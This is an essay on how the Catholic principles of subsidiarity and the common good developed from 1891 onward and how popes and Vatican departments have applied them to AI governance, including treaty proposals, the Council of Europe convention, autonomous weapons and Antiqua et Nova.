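# Subsidiarity and the common good in Catholic teaching on AI governance

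## Subsidiarity and the common good before AI, 1891 to 2020

Subsidiarity and the common good are principles of Catholic social teaching, the body of Church teaching on society, economics and politics that began with an 1891 letter on the condition of workers. Subsidiarity is a principle about who should decide, under which a larger body should help smaller ones do what they can do themselves and should not take the work over. The common good is the purpose those decisions should serve, which is to create the social conditions that let people, as groups and as individuals, reach their fulfilment. Popes and Vatican officials have applied both principles to artificial intelligence since 2024, but the principles developed in earlier disputes about factories, unions, banks and the welfare state.

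Leo XIII wrote that first letter, *Rerum Novarum*. He wanted the state to give wage earners special protection, and he ranked workers' associations, which many governments opposed, first among the remedies. Catholic writers call such associations intermediate bodies, meaning groups that stand between the individual and the state, such as families, unions, schools, churches and professional bodies.

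Later popes returned to the subject, often on anniversaries of *Rerum Novarum*. In *Centesimus Annus*, written for the centenary, John Paul II (1991) said that the Church has "no models to present". He argued that workable models come from people who confront concrete problems in their own historical situation, and that the Church's teaching gives them an orientation.

### How much weight a document carries

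The Vatican texts on AI come in several forms, and Catholics do not owe them all the same deference. An encyclical is a letter from the pope, usually on faith, morals or society, and it ranks high. Pius XII wrote in 1950 that Catholics may not dismiss an encyclical with the excuse that the pope was not using his supreme teaching power (quoted in Omnes' *Pope's teachings*). Papal messages rank much lower. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN puts them in its last category, with homilies and audiences.

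A note comes from a dicastery, a department of the Vatican's central administration. The pope approves it but does not sign it as his own letter. Catholic News Service's *Mary, mother of Jesus and all believers, is not co-redeemer, Vatican says* reported that the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith issued its 2025 note on the titles of Mary this way.

The ranking of papal documents is only approximate. EWTN puts the *motu proprio*, a document the pope issues on his own initiative, at the top, while InfoVaticana's *What types of pontifical documents are there?* (2025) puts it fifth. The bishops of the Second Vatican Council (1962–65) told Catholics to judge a teaching's weight by the character of the document, how often the pope repeats the teaching and his manner of speaking. So a claim in a papal message gains weight if the same pope or a successor repeats it in an encyclical.

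### The argument of 1931

The classic statement of subsidiarity comes from Pius XI's 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno*, issued for the fortieth anniversary of Leo's letter. In paragraphs 78 to 80, Pius diagnoses a problem and then states the principle.

Pius XI wrote that individualism had nearly wiped out a once rich life of associations, leaving "virtually only individuals and the State". His first complaint was that this harmed the state, which had taken on all the burdens the wrecked associations used to carry and was being crushed by "almost infinite tasks and duties".

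He then states the principle that it is "gravely wrong" for the community to take from people what they can manage by their own efforts, and an injustice to assign to a larger and higher association what smaller ones can do. He reasons that social activity ought to help the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them". The name "subsidiarity" comes from *subsidium*, the Latin for help.

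The rule covers only what smaller associations can do. Pius XI opened the same paragraph by conceding that conditions had changed, and that only large associations could now do many things small ones once did. A task may therefore move upward when conditions change, but whoever wants to move it has to show that they have changed.

Under Pius XI's rule in *Quadragesimo Anno*, a higher body has no claim to a task that a lower body can manage, even if the higher body could do it better or a little more cheaply. That reading fits his attack on socialism later in the letter, where he objected to sacrificing liberty and other higher goods to the most efficient production.

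In paragraph 80, Pius XI turned to the state's own role. The state should let subordinate groups handle matters "of lesser importance", which would otherwise scatter its efforts. It can then do more freely and powerfully what it alone can do: "directing, watching, urging, restraining". He expected the state's authority to grow as a result, so this is not an argument for a weak state.

Pius XI did not say who should handle a grave matter that a small body can manage perfectly well. Paragraph 79 lets the lower body keep whatever it can do, which supports leaving the matter there. Paragraph 80 lets it keep lesser matters, which gives some grounds for moving a grave one to a higher body.

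Pius XI's practical programme has aged less well than his principle of subsidiarity. He wanted self-governing guilds for each industry and profession, and he reported fears that the state-recognised syndicates of the day were substituting the state for free activity. *Quadragesimo anno (1931)* (2019), a chapter in a volume edited by Gerard V. Bradley and E. Christian Brugger, finds that subsidiarity and social justice became fixtures of Catholic teaching, while the Church had considerably downgraded the guild scheme by the time of John XXIII, pope from 1958 to 1963.

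### Power in private hands

Pius XI worried about unlimited competition as well as an overgrown state. In paragraph 88 of *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), he argued that free competition is useful within limits but cannot direct economic life. He thought it had already destroyed itself, because competition without limits lets only the strongest survive. It had produced an "economic dictatorship" of a few people, many of whom did not own the wealth they commanded but were trustees and managing directors of other people's invested funds. Those who controlled money also controlled credit, to the point that "no one can breathe against their will".

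In paragraphs 105 to 110 he described the consequences. Powerful men fight each other for economic supremacy, and for control of the state so that they can use its resources and authority in that struggle. Then states fight each other. In the process the government, which ought to judge between interests, becomes their slave.

Pius XI wanted public authority to set definite limits on free competition, and "still more" on economic dictatorship, in the matters that properly belong to government. He also conceded to the moderate socialists that the state may rightly reserve certain kinds of property to itself, because such property carries too much power to leave safely with private individuals.

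He argued all of this from social justice and the common good, not from subsidiarity. Subsidiarity did not clearly apply, because the rule in paragraph 79 concerns higher associations that absorb lower ones. He pictured these associations as a graduated order with the state at the top, and a bank does not obviously rank above a family in that order. Subsidiarity has only a supporting role in paragraph 88, where he remarked that the state will protect a just economic order more easily once it sheds burdens that are not its own.

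The distinction later narrowed slightly. The Vatican's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2004) states in one clause that monopolies help to undermine subsidiarity, but does not explain how. John Paul II gave the state a right to intervene when monopolies delay or obstruct development, but he listed this right separately, before his discussion of subsidiarity.

### Why the common good is not a total of private interests

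The Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et Spes* (1965) gives the usual definition of the common good in paragraph 26, as "the sum of those conditions of social life" which give groups and their members fairly full and ready access to their own fulfilment. It then lists things that everyone needs for a truly human life, including food, shelter, education, employment, privacy and freedom in religion.

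The bishops used "sum" to mean a total of conditions, not of private interests. If ten mills pollute a river and together earn more from doing so than the villagers downstream lose, adding up private interests favors letting the pollution continue. On the Catholic view, that calculation leaves out what matters, because a clean river is part of what both the villagers and the mill owners need to live there at all. In paragraph 40 of *Centesimus annus*, John Paul II used the natural environment as an example of a good that market forces alone cannot safeguard.

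The Vatican's Compendium calls the common good "indivisible" because people can attain, increase and protect it only together. It belongs to each person as well as to everyone, so a large gain for most does not by itself justify ruining a few. The Compendium concludes that an elected government must look to the effective good of the minority as well as what the majority wants.

John Paul II gave a further reason to distrust sums of interests. He complained that democracies sometimes weigh demands by the votes or money of the groups behind them, which distorts the interests being added. He wanted the state to assess and integrate those interests by "a balanced hierarchy of values".

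A sceptic can fairly object that a sum at least gives a procedure, whereas a hierarchy needs somebody to do the ranking. John Paul II answered that the dignity and rights of the person set the order. That rules out some things, such as oppressing a minority to increase prosperity, but it helps much less in ranking two decent uses of the same public money.

According to the 2004 Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church, every form of social life has its own common good, from the family and the business enterprise up to the community of nations. The Second Vatican Council's Gaudium et Spes had already observed that interdependence was giving the common good a "universal complexion", with duties towards the whole human race. The related principle of the universal destination of goods holds that the goods of the earth are for everyone, which limits private property. The Compendium extended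 this principle to "knowledge, technology and know-how".

### Do not absorb, and do help

The Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church describes subsidiarity in a negative sense, which requires the state not to restrict the living space of society's smaller groups or supplant their initiative, and a positive sense, which requires higher bodies to give lower ones economic, institutional and legal assistance. John Paul II combined the two in paragraph 48 of Centesimus Annus, where he wrote that a higher community should not interfere in the internal life of a lower one and deprive it of its functions, but should support it when needed and help it coordinate its work with the rest of society.

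Subsidiarity limits what higher authorities may do and also requires them to help, but people often quote one half without the other. The Jesuit Social Research Institute's *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity* objects to Americans who invoked the principle in favour of welfare cuts and of block grants, the lump sums that Washington hands to the states. The objection is sound as far as it goes, since a government that withdraws without sending help follows only half the principle. But those Americans had some basis for their case. John Paul II criticised the "Social Assistance State" for draining human energies, multiplying agencies and spending enormously, though he did not treat the withdrawal of support as a cure. Francis, in his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, paired subsidiarity with solidarity, the duty to treat the good of others as a shared responsibility, which makes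 the one-sided reading harder to defend.

Sometimes a higher body has to do a lower body's job itself rather than just help. John Paul II called this a "substitute function" and limited it to exceptional circumstances, when a part of society or business is too weak or too new to be equal to the task. The reasons must be urgent and touch the common good, and the intervention must be "as brief as possible", so that society does not lose the function permanently and the state does not grow at the expense of freedom. The Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church also allows substitution when only public authority can correct a serious social imbalance or injustice. It too limits substitution to the time absolutely necessary, and it makes the common good the criterion for every such decision.

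These conditions reduce to a short test for any proposed takeover:

1. Can the lower body do the task?
2. If it cannot do so alone, would help suffice?
3. If help would not suffice, does the takeover end when the need ends?

The test applies to tasks that a higher body takes from a lower one, not to the state's own work of directing, watching, urging and restraining, which needs no end date.

When a widow of eighty-four has had a stroke and lives with her son's family, for example, the family can provide only part of her care. They can cook, keep her company and notice when something is wrong, probably better than anyone else could. John Paul II thought that the people closest to a need generally understand it best. But the family cannot lift her several times a night and also hold down two jobs, and none of them is a nurse. It is therefore more useful to ask who can do each part of a task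 than who can do all of it.

A visiting nurse, a hoist, paid leave and a day of respite each week might be enough for a family to care for an elderly relative at home. John Paul II asked for this kind of policy in paragraph 49 of *Centesimus Annus*, where he wanted families to have the resources to care for the elderly so that they would not have to live apart. If the help is enough, a town that moves her into a municipal home instead has failed the test of subsidiarity, even if the home costs less.

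If the son falls ill and the package no longer covers his mother's care, the town is right to take her in. The placement is consistent with subsidiarity if it has a review date and a nurse ready to resume the visits, but not if it drags on because the town has already paid for the bed. In either case, the town's inspectors keep visiting the home, because oversight was always the state's job.

If she will never be well enough to return, the need has no end, and the rule that help should be brief gives no guidance. Pius XI's concession about changed conditions fits that case better, because it lets the town keep the task permanently. The first question, whether the family can cope, is harder because someone has to decide it, and an exhausted family says it cannot while a treasury looking for savings says it can. Pius XI wanted the state to judge such disputes as "supreme arbitress, free from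 all partiality", but here the state is one of the parties.

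## The 2024 peace message and its call for a binding AI treaty

The Catholic Church keeps 1 January as the World Day of Peace, and the pope publishes a message for it each year. Francis devoted the 2024 message, which he signed on 8 December 2023, to artificial intelligence. He addressed it to heads of state, religious leaders and civil society as well as to Catholics. A papal message carries much less weight than an encyclical, but Francis ended this one by asking governments for a binding international treaty on AI. His request raises the question of subsidiarity at the global level, where the issue is what the international community may take over from individual states.

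### From good intentions to a treaty

Francis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, started from the claim that technology is not neutral. People choose what to research and build, and their choices reflect the values of their time and culture. An AI system's effects on people depend on its design, the aims of its owners and makers, and where and how people use it. Nobody can therefore assume in advance that AI will do good.

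Francis also thought it was not enough to presume that designers will act ethically. He saw a need for new or strengthened bodies to examine the ethical issues and protect the rights of people who use AI or are affected by it. Even a company that is sincere about ethics can judge its own product too favorably. Francis added in section 4 that when the criteria behind a decision are unclear, producers may escape their obligation to act for the benefit of the community.

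He did not say who should set up these bodies or at what level, so a hospital's ethics committee, a national regulator or a UN agency would all fit his description.

In section 5, Francis turned to automated decisions about mortgages, jobs, asylum, welfare and the chance that a convict will offend again. He thought such systems were especially prone to bias because they lack "different levels of mediation", so that errors multiply. He did not explain the mechanism further, but suppose a bank has 300 branches. A prejudiced loan officer at one branch harms only the applicants there, and a manager may notice. If the bank replaces all its officers with one scoring program, the same prejudice reaches every applicant, and no one between the program and the applicants has the authority to correct it.

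In section 8, Francis argued that sovereign states are responsible for regulating the use of AI internally, but that because of its "global scale", international organisations can also play a decisive role by helping states reach agreements and coordinating how they apply and enforce them. He then urged nations to adopt a binding treaty that regulates the development and use of AI "in its many forms".

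Francis argued only briefly for this broad treaty, on the grounds that AI is global in scale. Electricity and accountancy are also global, and nobody concludes that either needs a treaty. A harm that national laws cannot deal with would justify one, but Francis did not say which harms he had in mind.

### Subsidiarity without the word

Francis never used the word "subsidiarity" in the message. Outside the footnotes he named the common good once, in section 2, where he wanted research directed "towards the pursuit of peace and the common good". Presenting the message as an application of the two principles is therefore an interpretation, but a reasonable one, because several of its proposals fit them.

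Francis places international action "alongside" states' responsibility to regulate AI at home, so the treaty would add to their work without replacing it. He also asks that regulation encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, by "encouraging individual or group initiatives". His footnote points to paragraph 177 of *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, which used nearly the same words about what states should do within their own borders. In 2023 he applied the idea to international rules, in keeping with the part of subsidiarity that asks higher authorities to help smaller groups act.

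Francis also wanted debates about regulation to take account of "the poor, the powerless and others who often go unheard". This is weaker than subsidiarity, because a governing body could listen carefully to a fishing village and still make the decision itself. Under subsidiarity, it would also have to consider whether the village should decide.

The clearest link to subsidiarity is in footnote 15, which supports the sentence on international organisations with paragraphs 170 to 175 of *Fratelli Tutti*. There Francis called for stronger international institutions with the power to impose sanctions, and he preferred multilateral agreements to bilateral ones because they protect weaker states better. He named subsidiarity in paragraph 175, but applied it to civil society groups, which make up for the international community's failings and complement the work of the state. The principle therefore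 serves as a reason to welcome such groups, not as a limit on the powers an international body may take from a government.

### Whether subsidiarity permits a world treaty

Earlier popes did set that limit. In *Pacem in Terris* (1963), written in the months after the Cuban missile crisis, John XXIII argued for a worldwide public authority. In paragraph 140 he applied subsidiarity to its relations with states, as it applies to a state's relations with families and associations. The world authority should take up problems too grave, vast and urgent for individual governments to solve. In paragraph 141 he wrote that it should not restrict states' sphere of action or take over their functions. Its purpose was to create conditions in which governments, citizens and intermediate bodies could do their own work more securely.

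Benedict XVI repeated both points in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009). In paragraph 67 he asked for a true world political authority, bound by law and with effective power. In paragraph 57 he warned that global governance would become tyrannical unless it worked through several cooperating levels. Catholic teaching therefore allows world-level rules in principle. A treaty is also more limited than the authority these two popes described, since it binds only the states that agree to it.

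It is harder to decide which parts of AI governance qualify, but the three questions that apply to any takeover help. The first is whether states can do the task themselves, and for much of AI they can. A government can decide whether its hospitals must have a doctor check an automated diagnosis, and whether its welfare office may use a scoring program at all. It can do much less if someone abroad releases a voice-cloning model that swindlers then use on its pensioners. It can prosecute the swindlers it catches, but it cannot undo the model's release.

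Help from an international body is sometimes enough. A small country may have nobody able to test an advanced model, and the body could lend it experts without taking over any decision. But help does not solve the problem when restraint is worthwhile only if others show it too. Suppose two neighbouring states would each give up autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, if the other did the same. Neither can secure that outcome alone, even with good lawyers and engineers, so they need a commitment that binds both.

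The last question is whether the takeover ends when the need does. In this case the need may never end, and Pius XI's allowance for changed conditions covers a takeover that continues. A treaty with regular reviews would at least keep someone checking whether the need remains.

By this reasoning, subsidiarity permits a treaty on harms that cross borders and comes close to requiring one for weapons. It does not support a treaty on AI "in its many forms" if that phrase means detailed rules for every use. For example, an international rule on how a village school may mark essays would take over a decision the school can make itself.

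Citizens of a democracy still have a reasonable complaint. Ministers negotiate a treaty, a parliament mostly accepts or rejects the whole text, and a later majority cannot amend it alone. If a country with few doctors wanted looser rules on automated diagnosis than the treaty allowed, its voters would have lost a choice that chiefly concerned them. Under Catholic teaching, this is more than a procedural complaint, because Pius XI wanted smaller bodies to keep the tasks they could manage, even where a larger one would be more efficient.

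The best reply to this complaint is that voters never had a choice about cross-border harms. They cannot vote out a foreign company or a foreign general, but a treaty gives their government some say over both. This reply holds for weapons and the voice-cloning model, but it doesn't answer the complaint in the case of the country with few doctors, which the drafters should leave out of the treaty.

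Many cases fall between these. Training a very powerful model, for example, is a domestic business activity that may endanger people elsewhere, and governments will disagree about how much. John XXIII's criterion is whether states acting alone can handle the danger, but it cannot determine how great the danger is. Leo XIV returned to international institutions in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objected to what he proposed.

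### The Council of Europe's convention

When Francis called for a binding AI treaty, work on the closest thing to it was already well advanced. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, had a committee working on it from 2022 and adopted the text in May 2024. The Holy See, the papal government that represents the Church in diplomacy, sat on that committee as an observer, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*.

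The Council of Europe (2024) opened its framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. States that join must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They must also provide remedies when AI use violates people's rights, assess risks, and consider whether to ban some uses. Each state chooses how to apply the convention's aims to other private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU has declared that it will rely on its AI Act.

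The convention's design fits the principle of subsidiarity well. Each state carries out the principles in a way that suits its own legal system, appoints its own oversight body and may protect people more than the convention requires. Federal states can enter a reservation to preserve the division of powers between their central and regional governments. Any state may withdraw, and its withdrawal takes effect a little over three months later. At the international level, a conference of the parties receives reports, helps settle disputes and makes recommendations, but it has no power to punish anyone.

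That answers much of the democratic complaint, but if a state can leave within months and faces no penalty for laxity while it stays, its membership gives its neighbours little assurance. The exemptions are a greater weakness. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe therefore wrote rules mainly for matters that states could largely have handled at home, and omitted military AI, where they most need one another's restraint.

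Ratification has been slow. The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, which signed for its 27 members. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. Even if the remaining ratifications needed had come by the end of October, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

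China has not signed the convention and cannot yet join it. A state that took no part in the drafting can join only after the convention is in force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it. The Holy See has not signed either, although it took part in the drafting and is entitled to.

### The Holy See at the United Nations

At the UN's general meetings on AI, papal diplomats have called in broad terms for governance. In July 2025 the Vatican's secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, wrote on Leo XIV's behalf to the UN-backed AI for Good summit in Geneva. The Sunday Examiner's *AI must have ethical management, protect the human person, pope says* (2025) reported that the message urged leaders and experts to establish a network for the governance of AI and called for rules that go beyond usefulness and efficiency. In June 2026 the Holy See Mission to the UN (2026)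 welcomed the UN's new scientific panel on AI, whose job is to assess risks and publish the evidence. Such a panel fits subsidiarity well because it informs governments without taking decisions from them.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance the next month, also in Geneva. According to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative there, told the meeting that robust governance does not mean setting up obstacles "for their own sake" and that humans must oversee every critical choice an automated system makes. Pax Christi, a Catholic peace movement, sent an observer to the week's meetings. Pax Christi International's *Governing AI in Geneva* described young people, Indigenous representatives and civil society groups as still seeking a more active role. Two and a half years earlier, Francis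 had asked for such people to be heard.

### Autonomous weapons

The Holy See has been far more specific about weapons, and for longer. In the peace message, Francis called for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems" but did not propose a separate weapons treaty, as his diplomats had already done. The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023) reported that in September 2023 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, asked the UN for talks on a legally binding pact and a moratorium until the talks finished. Balestrero repeated both requests in Geneva in August 2024. In October 2025, the Holy See Mission to the UN (2025) backed the UN Secretary-General's call to conclude a binding ban within a year.

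Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that 130 states had expressed support for a binding instrument by May 2026. A conference that November was to decide on negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts landmines and similar arms. Leo XIV appealed to the states beforehand. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes his view that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control.

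The Holy See then gave the conference a working paper calling for an immediate moratorium and a binding two-tier instrument (InfoVaticana, *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas*, 2026). States would ban systems that select human beings as targets or may kill people by accident, and regulate the rest. The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an international organisation to oversee AI.

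Its main argument is moral. Soldiers must judge whether an attack is proportionate and who is a civilian, and the Holy See holds that such judgements require human virtues no machine has. That would be a reason for one country to disarm alone. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes a further warning that the algorithms of opposing sides might interact in unforeseen ways and "trigger a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". This better explains why the rule has to be international, because no government can prevent such an escalation by regulating only its own algorithms.

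InfoVaticana reported on 23 November 2026 that the Geneva negotiations had still not produced a treaty when the conference ended. The Secretary-General will almost certainly not get the binding ban he wanted by the end of the year.

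## Antiqua et Nova (2025): responsibility at every level of society

In the 2024 peace message, Francis looked mainly to states and international organisations to regulate AI. *Antiqua et Nova* (Latin for "ancient and new") spreads the responsibility much more widely. Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for Culture and Education and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, issued it jointly on 28 January 2025, two weeks after Francis approved it and ordered its publication. It is a note, which ranks below an encyclical, and is chiefly for people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops.

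Governance takes up a small part of the 117 paragraphs in Antiqua et Nova. Its main subject is the difference between human and artificial intelligence. Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University, writing in Commonweal (2025), considered the sharp distinction between the two a central contribution. The dicasteries argue that AI systems perform tasks by computing over data, while human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body, lives among others and seeks the truth. A machine has no conscience and cannot accept the consequences of an act, so only people are moral agents. Therefore, when an AI system causes harm, some person or group must answer for it, and someone must identify who that is.

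### The two paragraphs on subsidiarity

*Antiqua et Nova* mentions subsidiarity twice. In paragraph 42 it assigns responsibility for managing AI wisely to "every level of society", guided by subsidiarity and the other principles of Catholic social teaching. This rules out leaving AI entirely to companies or entirely to governments, but it does not divide the work among them.

Antiqua et Nova states in paragraph 110 that people cannot always foresee the effects of a use of AI at the start, so responses should follow at all levels as the effects become clearer. Individual users, families, civil society, corporations, institutions, governments and international organisations should each work at their "proper" level.

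The unpredictability of technology is a fairly good argument for subsidiarity, although Antiqua et Nova does not develop it. If nobody can predict what a technology will do, it helps to have many people watching, and those closest to it often notice its effects first. A teacher may see within a term that pupils who rely on a chatbot can no longer plan an essay, long before the education ministry has any figures.

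But people close to a system cannot see some of its effects. A rejected job applicant sees only one rejection, so finding out that a hiring program rejects older people more often requires access to thousands of applications. Waiting for effects to become clear is also a bad policy when nobody can undo them, as with the release of a voice-cloning model. In paragraph 50, the dicasteries also quote Francis's demand that people evaluate new technologies before using them, and in paragraph 103 they call for a clear stand against applications that inherently threaten human life and dignity. They do not say who should carry out the evaluation.

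Antiqua et Nova names the principle of subsidiarity, which Francis's 2024 message did not, and gives users, families and companies a share of the responsibility. It is weaker than the message on international law. It often quotes the message and does not withdraw its call for a binding treaty, but the ethical and practical sections do not repeat that call. A footnote quotes a more limited statement from 2023, in which Francis welcomed the efforts of international organisations to regulate AI.

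*Antiqua et Nova* also omits an earlier idea that would have given civil society a definite role. In 2020, as Banchoff recalls in *Commonweal*, Francis wanted people to create "intermediate social bodies" that would express the ethical sensibilities of users and educators.

### The common good as a test of each use

*Antiqua et Nova* asks people to evaluate individual applications of AI in particular contexts rather than AI as a whole (paragraph 110). They should examine an application's purpose, the means it uses, and the view of the human person built into it, all of which must respect human dignity and promote the common good (paragraph 42). Efficiency does not justify violating either (paragraph 54), and the common good includes "the entire human family" (paragraph 55). Quoting Francis, the document adds that a vision of the common good should inspire the ethic that accompanies AI (paragraph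 48).

The remarks on healthcare in *Antiqua et Nova* show how the test works. A hospital might use a program to rank patients for treatment by their likely cost. Treating more people with the same money is a decent purpose, but the ranking may penalise the frailest patients, and it values people by how much they cost. In paragraph 75 the dicasteries reject any system that decides who receives treatment mainly on economic grounds. They welcome a program that helps a doctor with a diagnosis, provided the doctor still decides on treatment. The two programs might run on much the same software, so it makes sense to test each use rather than the technology.

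The test can therefore rule things out, but it does not determine who applies it, because paragraph 43 offers a closely related criterion, the dignity of every person, to developers, owners, operators, regulators and users. A hospital's ethics board could approve a program that the national regulator refuses, even if both asked the same questions in good faith.

### Who answers for a decision

In paragraphs 44 to 46, the dicasteries identify two obstacles to accountability. Very deep neural networks are hard to understand, which makes it hard to establish why a system produced a bad result, and bad results may appear only years later. The dicasteries want human decision-makers to bear ultimate responsibility, with accountability at each stage of a decision. Responsibility starts with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, but users share it. People who act on a system's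 output remain responsible for the power they have delegated to it. Regulation should keep every legal entity accountable for its use of AI and all the consequences.

This approach follows a system from its maker to its user, so an investigator can ask at each step who decided what. It also gives the user a heavy responsibility. A doctor who follows a program's advice can answer for it only if she can find out how often the program is wrong, and for which patients. Otherwise she takes the blame for a choice that the manufacturer largely made. The dicasteries do ask for transparent algorithms, but subsidiarity would have given them a stronger argument, because it obliges higher bodies to help lower ones, and the doctor needs their help to get this information.

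*Antiqua et Nova* warns about corporate power over AI but says little about a remedy. It states that a few powerful companies control mainstream AI applications, which raises "significant ethical concerns" (paragraph 53). No single person can oversee the vast datasets, so accountability is poorly defined, and a company could use AI for its own gain or to steer public opinion. The document also warns that a few large corporations could keep the value AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it (paragraph 64). It encourages a variety of economic and financial institutions (paragraph 65), but does not discuss competition law, public ownership or a duty to share technology.

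*Antiqua et Nova* expresses concern about the concentration of power over AI, and it asks users, nonprofits, governments and international organisations to make sure that AI is used for the good of all. It does not give these groups a say in how a company builds the technology. Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, therefore goes beyond the text when he writes in the National Catholic Reporter (2026) that the note condemns the monopolisation of AI and recommends giving them a voice in its creation.

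The list also leaves open where a company ranks. It places corporations between civil society and institutions, as one more participant with duties. By contrast, *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (2025) ranks three levels of control, from the user through the community to the platform at the top. Leo XIV addressed the position of technology companies in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

### Deepfakes

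Deepfakes are false images, video or audio made or edited with AI. They are a fair test of the note's approach because they can harm anyone from a single person to a whole electorate. *Antiqua et Nova* discusses AI and misinformation in paragraphs 85 to 89, and distinguishes false content that spreads by accident from the "even more troubling" kind that people make to deceive or harm.

| Actor | What paragraphs 85 to 89 ask |
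|---|---|
| Users | Check that content is true before sharing it, do not share degrading or hateful material, and use judgement online |
| Producers of AI systems and content | Commit to truth and accuracy in what the systems process and publish, and verify the content they produce |
| Regulators | Regulate AI-generated fake media carefully (no measure or level of government named) |
| Families, civil society, institutions and international organisations | No task of their own beyond the general appeal to "all people of goodwill" |

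Elsewhere, the note gives schools the task of teaching critical thinking. Even so, its most detailed duties are for the people who cause the least trouble. A swindler won't check a video before passing it on, as an honest user would, and the dicasteries themselves consider deliberate deception the worse problem. The note is vaguest about regulation, the only measure that would do much to restrain swindlers.

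If a pupil uses a foreign app to fake a video of his teacher taking a bribe, the school can discipline him and defend the teacher, and his parents can make him apologise. Neither can remove the video from a website that ignores them. A court can order its removal, at least if the website operates within the country. Otherwise, the government needs help from another government. *Antiqua et Nova* does not separate problems into parts like this. Doing so makes it fairly obvious which level of society should handle each part, and subsidiarity explains why the school should keep the discipline.

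They also left out what the app's maker could have done. *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025), a study of how theologians and engineers view software, lists limiting harmful capabilities among technology companies' responsibilities under subsidiarity. A company that prevents its app from imitating real people without their consent does more for the teacher than one that only commits to accuracy.

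### A list without a rule for choosing

The main objection to the note is that it lists levels of society without explaining how to choose among them, or which prevails when two disagree. *Governing Governance* (2017), a study of institutional design, raises the general problem of how far down to delegate and how much freedom to give the lower levels. The older rules on when a higher body may take over a task answer part of this problem, but the dicasteries invoked subsidiarity without restating those rules or applying them to a case.

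Alexander Filipović, a professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, made a related criticism in a May 2025 essay for Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. He praised the account in *Antiqua et nova* of the human person as spiritual, bodily and relational, and found the note's practical sections clear. But he regretted that its discussion of governance stops at paragraph 42 and that it doesn't take up global regulation, even in the section on warfare. He also thought the note lacked a political perspective. He believed the dicasteries were right to worry about a few powerful companies, but said they did not ask what anyone could do about that power, or how to democratise AI and make it a public good.

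He is right about the companies, but his criticism on warfare needs a small qualification. Paragraph 100 repeats Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, though it does not mention a treaty or any other way to do so.

John Slattery and Joseph Vukov, two Catholic scholars who work on AI, reached a similar verdict in the Jesuit magazine *America* (2025). They called the note the clearest Catholic theology of AI to date, but asked how governments could pass the watermarking and transparency laws needed against deepfakes. Word on Fire's *The Vatican's AI Ethics Trajectory* (2025) is more generous and presents the note as a move towards policy compared with the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a broad statement of principles that a Vatican academy issued with Microsoft and IBM in 2020. The note's account of harms is far more specific and does move towards policy, but its account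 of who should act does not.

Scholars can add detail that the dicasteries left out and still not specify who should act. In *Ethical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of the Catholic Church*, Trębski (2025) derived requirements for warfare, healthcare and employment from Church teaching. The requirements for hospitals include regular audits for bias and a way for staff to override bad recommendations. But he organized the requirements by sector rather than by level of society, so he did not specify whether the hospital, the manufacturer or the health ministry should run the audits.

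Antiqua et Nova did not need to design a regulator, because parents and pastors do not need draft legislation and John Paul II had said that the Church has no models to present. These reasons do less to justify omitting how to choose which level of society should act, since subsidiarity is meant to guide that choice.

### CAPP-USA's test

In March 2026 CAPP-USA tried to supply the missing rule. It is the United States affiliate of a Vatican foundation that John Paul II set up in 1993 to promote Catholic social teaching. Its *Subsidiarity in the Age of AI* quotes paragraph 42 of the note and proposes a "subsidiarity test" to find the level closest to those a decision affects at which people can make it responsibly.

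CAPP-USA then assigns tasks to three levels. Local communities look for harmful bias in schools, hiring systems and medical technology. National governments protect privacy, workers and fair competition. International cooperation deals with risks that cross borders, such as autonomous weapons. CAPP-USA answers the objection that global platforms operate across borders by saying that a higher level can set common standards while lower ones decide how to apply them. It offers the EU's data protection law as a partial model, because the baseline rules are European but enforcement stays closer to the person affected.

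CAPP-USA's approach improves on the note because it starts at the lowest level and requires anyone who wants to move a decision higher to show that the problem exceeds the level below. CAPP-USA admits that local bodies may lack the expertise and that without help they will defer to higher levels, so it calls for funding for local ethics boards, training for municipal officials and support for independent auditors.

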